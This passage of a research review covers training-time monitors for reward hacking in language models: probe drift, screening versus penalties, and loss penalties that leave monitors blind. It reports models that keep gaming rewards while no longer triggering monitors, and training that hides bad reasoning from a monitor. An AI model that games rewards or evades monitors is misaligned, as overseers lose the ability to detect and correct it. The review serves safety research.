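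In the earlier benchmark, a penalty from a probe with about 80 percent accuracy also prevented gaming in all three runs, while one of three runs with a simulated 90 percent monitor ended in gaming. The earlier probe was trained on examples of gaming on the same kind of problem, which may explain why this seems to contradict the later result. In the later study, a probe trained on gaming from the coding environment also suppressed gaming. It showed no drift when the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied its examples. On seven new seeds, it still suppressed gaming but drifted about as much as the general deception probe, so a low rate of gaming doesn't show that a monitor is still working.

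Screening can also fail by removing too many answers. In one of the December runs, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all answers. This left fewer honest answers to learn from, so the gaming that the probe missed had a larger influence on each update.

### What better designs achieved

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and used the probes for screening instead of penalties. The table compares the results with those from training without a monitor.

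| Environment and monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | 22.4 points less gaming |
| Medical, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points less gaming |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | 9 points less gaming |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points less gaming |

Both medical designs reduced gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The improved medical probe caught 75 percent of gaming on the benchmark but also flagged 48 percent of honest answers. It would be nearly useless for raising alerts, because a person would have to read about half of all honest answers. But using it as a screen during training lowered performance by only 1.2 points, since the algorithm could still learn from the remaining honest answers.

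The biography probe shows how much a benchmark can overstate recall. It caught 68 percent of the gaming in its test set but only about 30 percent as gaming spread during training. Using easier problems and screening slightly weakened the probe's effect, so these changes don't always help.

The biography judge did much better but didn't fully restore accuracy. The share of facts that the reference text supported was 11 percent without a monitor, 32 percent with the improved judge, and 49 percent for a model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented gaming without affecting performance. They also stress that these environments have known loopholes and clear labels, which a developer facing an unknown exploit wouldn't have.

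### Penalties through the reward and through the loss

All these penalties reach the model through its reward. A probe is a differentiable function of the model's activations, so a developer can instead add its score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The training algorithm can then calculate how to change each of the model's weights to reduce that score. This puts much more direct pressure on the probe than a reward does.

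Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, compared the two methods. Their monitor uses Representational Effective Theory (RET), which compresses the history of a model's activations into a small set of numbers and learns to predict how those numbers will change. They built it before the model had begun to game its reward, using activations recorded while gpt-oss-20b read examples of gaming and honest work written by another language model.

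The monitor flagged all 278 gaming answers and 14 of the 275 honest ones in a set of 553 answers from a version of gpt-oss-20b that had learned to game its tests. The researchers then trained the original model again for 720 steps, with three seeds per method. One set of runs used reward shaping, which changes the reward to guide learning. Each flagged token (a word or part of a word) drew a 4-point penalty, and an answer with many high-scoring tokens lost its reward for passing the tests.

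Gaming stayed near zero in all three runs, and the models passed more tests honestly than models trained without a monitor. A linear probe used as the monitor worked about as well. Afterwards, the researchers ran the same 553 answers through the trained models, and both monitors still flagged nearly all the gaming, with few false alarms.

The direct loss penalties gave very different results. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried four monitors, again with three seeds each. By step 720, none of the monitors flagged any of the 278 gaming answers across the 12 runs. Gaming had returned in ten runs but remained near zero in the other two, so the lack of flags did not show whether the model was gaming.

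The RET monitor could still distinguish gaming tokens from honest ones, however. Its AUROC was 0.992 to 0.993, compared with 0.995 before training. Gaming tokens still scored higher than honest ones, but too few passed the old threshold. A new threshold might restore the alarms, though the researchers haven't tested whether this would make the monitor useful in further training.

Choosing a new threshold may not restore a detector's accuracy after a model has been trained against it. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a probe for harmful answers had an AUROC of 0.30 after 400 updates that trained a Mistral model directly against it. The probe usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, so no threshold would have made it a good detector. New linear probes fitted to the changed model reached 0.83 to 0.87, which shows that its activations still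 distinguished harmful answers from safe ones, but fitting those probes required a new set of labelled activations.

It is less clear why reward penalties preserved Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitors but not those of Wong and colleagues. One likely reason is that the RET monitor had learned from examples of the specific exploits and caught nearly all of them. Gaming was then almost never rewarded, so the algorithm had few successful cases to reinforce. The two studies also used different models, tasks and penalties. Neither tested whether a monitor keeps working through a much longer run or against an unanticipated exploit.

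### The six-detector study's mitigation results

Shihab and colleagues report that their mitigation techniques reduced gaming by 54.6 percent and performance by 9.1 percent. If the same reduction applied to the 21.3 percent of episodes that experts labelled as gaming, about 9.7 percent of episodes would still involve gaming.

| Technique | Reduction in gaming | Loss of performance | Extra computation |
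|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rebalancing | 32.4% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Behavioural constraints | 28.1% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| Multi-objective rewards | 41.3% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| Combined approach | 54.6% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The 2025 version names these techniques but doesn't explain how they work or whether they use the detectors' flags. The combined approach needs less extra computation than adversarial training alone, so it can't be all four techniques run in full. The paper also doesn't specify how the remaining gaming was counted. If the detectors counted it, a technique that made gaming harder to detect would look like one that prevented it.

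The abstract gives 54.6 percent as the maximum reduction in gaming, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the three simulated applications. Gaming in those applications fell from between 11.6 and 18.7 percent of episodes to between 2.9 and 4.2 percent. Even a fall from the lowest starting rate to the highest final rate would be a reduction of 64 percent.

The researchers describe the 54.6 percent reduction as a result for favourable conditions. In real use, they expect that changing data will require continual retraining, false alarms will cause problems, people will disagree about objectives, and agents will learn to avoid the detectors. They suggest that developers of safety-critical systems may have to settle for a reduction of 30 to 40 percent to protect performance.

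The 2026 version includes a language model experiment that does feed the verdict back. When the detectors flagged gaming, the system lowered the scores of answers that exploited formatting by 20 percent, varied the judge or filtered the training data. People then preferred the trained model's answers 60.4 percent of the time, up from 52.1 percent. The correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings was 0.82, compared with 0.61 without these measures. These results are more convincing than the reduction in gaming, because human ratings don't depend on the detectors. But Shihab and colleagues tested only judges that stayed fixed during training, and warn that models may adapt over longer runs.

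### Holding monitors back or training with them

One response to these results is to keep some monitors out of training entirely, so that they can still be used to test its effects. The same reasoning applies to monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as those that read its activations. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), citing Baker and colleagues (2025), reports that training directly against a monitor of a model's reasoning can preserve the bad behaviour while making it harder to recognise.

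Keeping a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the judge used in training lost 43 percent of its accuracy, and three judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 percent on the same answers. A held-out judge is therefore a poor independent test if it has the same weaknesses as the training judge. Hidden tests or human readers would be better, because their errors are less likely to match those of the monitor used in training.

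The opposing view is that banning training with monitors would give up a useful tool too early. Nanda's *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026) defends research into such methods, partly in response to criticism of the company Goodfire for investing in it. Nanda doesn't know whether using them to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but he thinks they could plausibly help safety a great deal and that it would be a mistake not to find out. He sees little immediate risk or benefit, because the methods are hard to fit into the systems that train those models.

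The reward-shaping results support this view, at least for known exploits, and the failures suggest some safeguards. A developer can use a probe in the reward or for screening rather than in the loss. They can also run known examples of gaming through the model at regular intervals, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, and refit the monitor when it stops flagging them. This only covers the kinds of gaming in those examples, so the developer would still need a separate check for new kinds.

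The two approaches are compatible if a developer trains with one monitor and reserves a different kind for testing. The developer must also avoid using the reserved monitor for routine decisions. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the reserved monitor stops raising alarms, its verdicts are influencing training through those adjustments.
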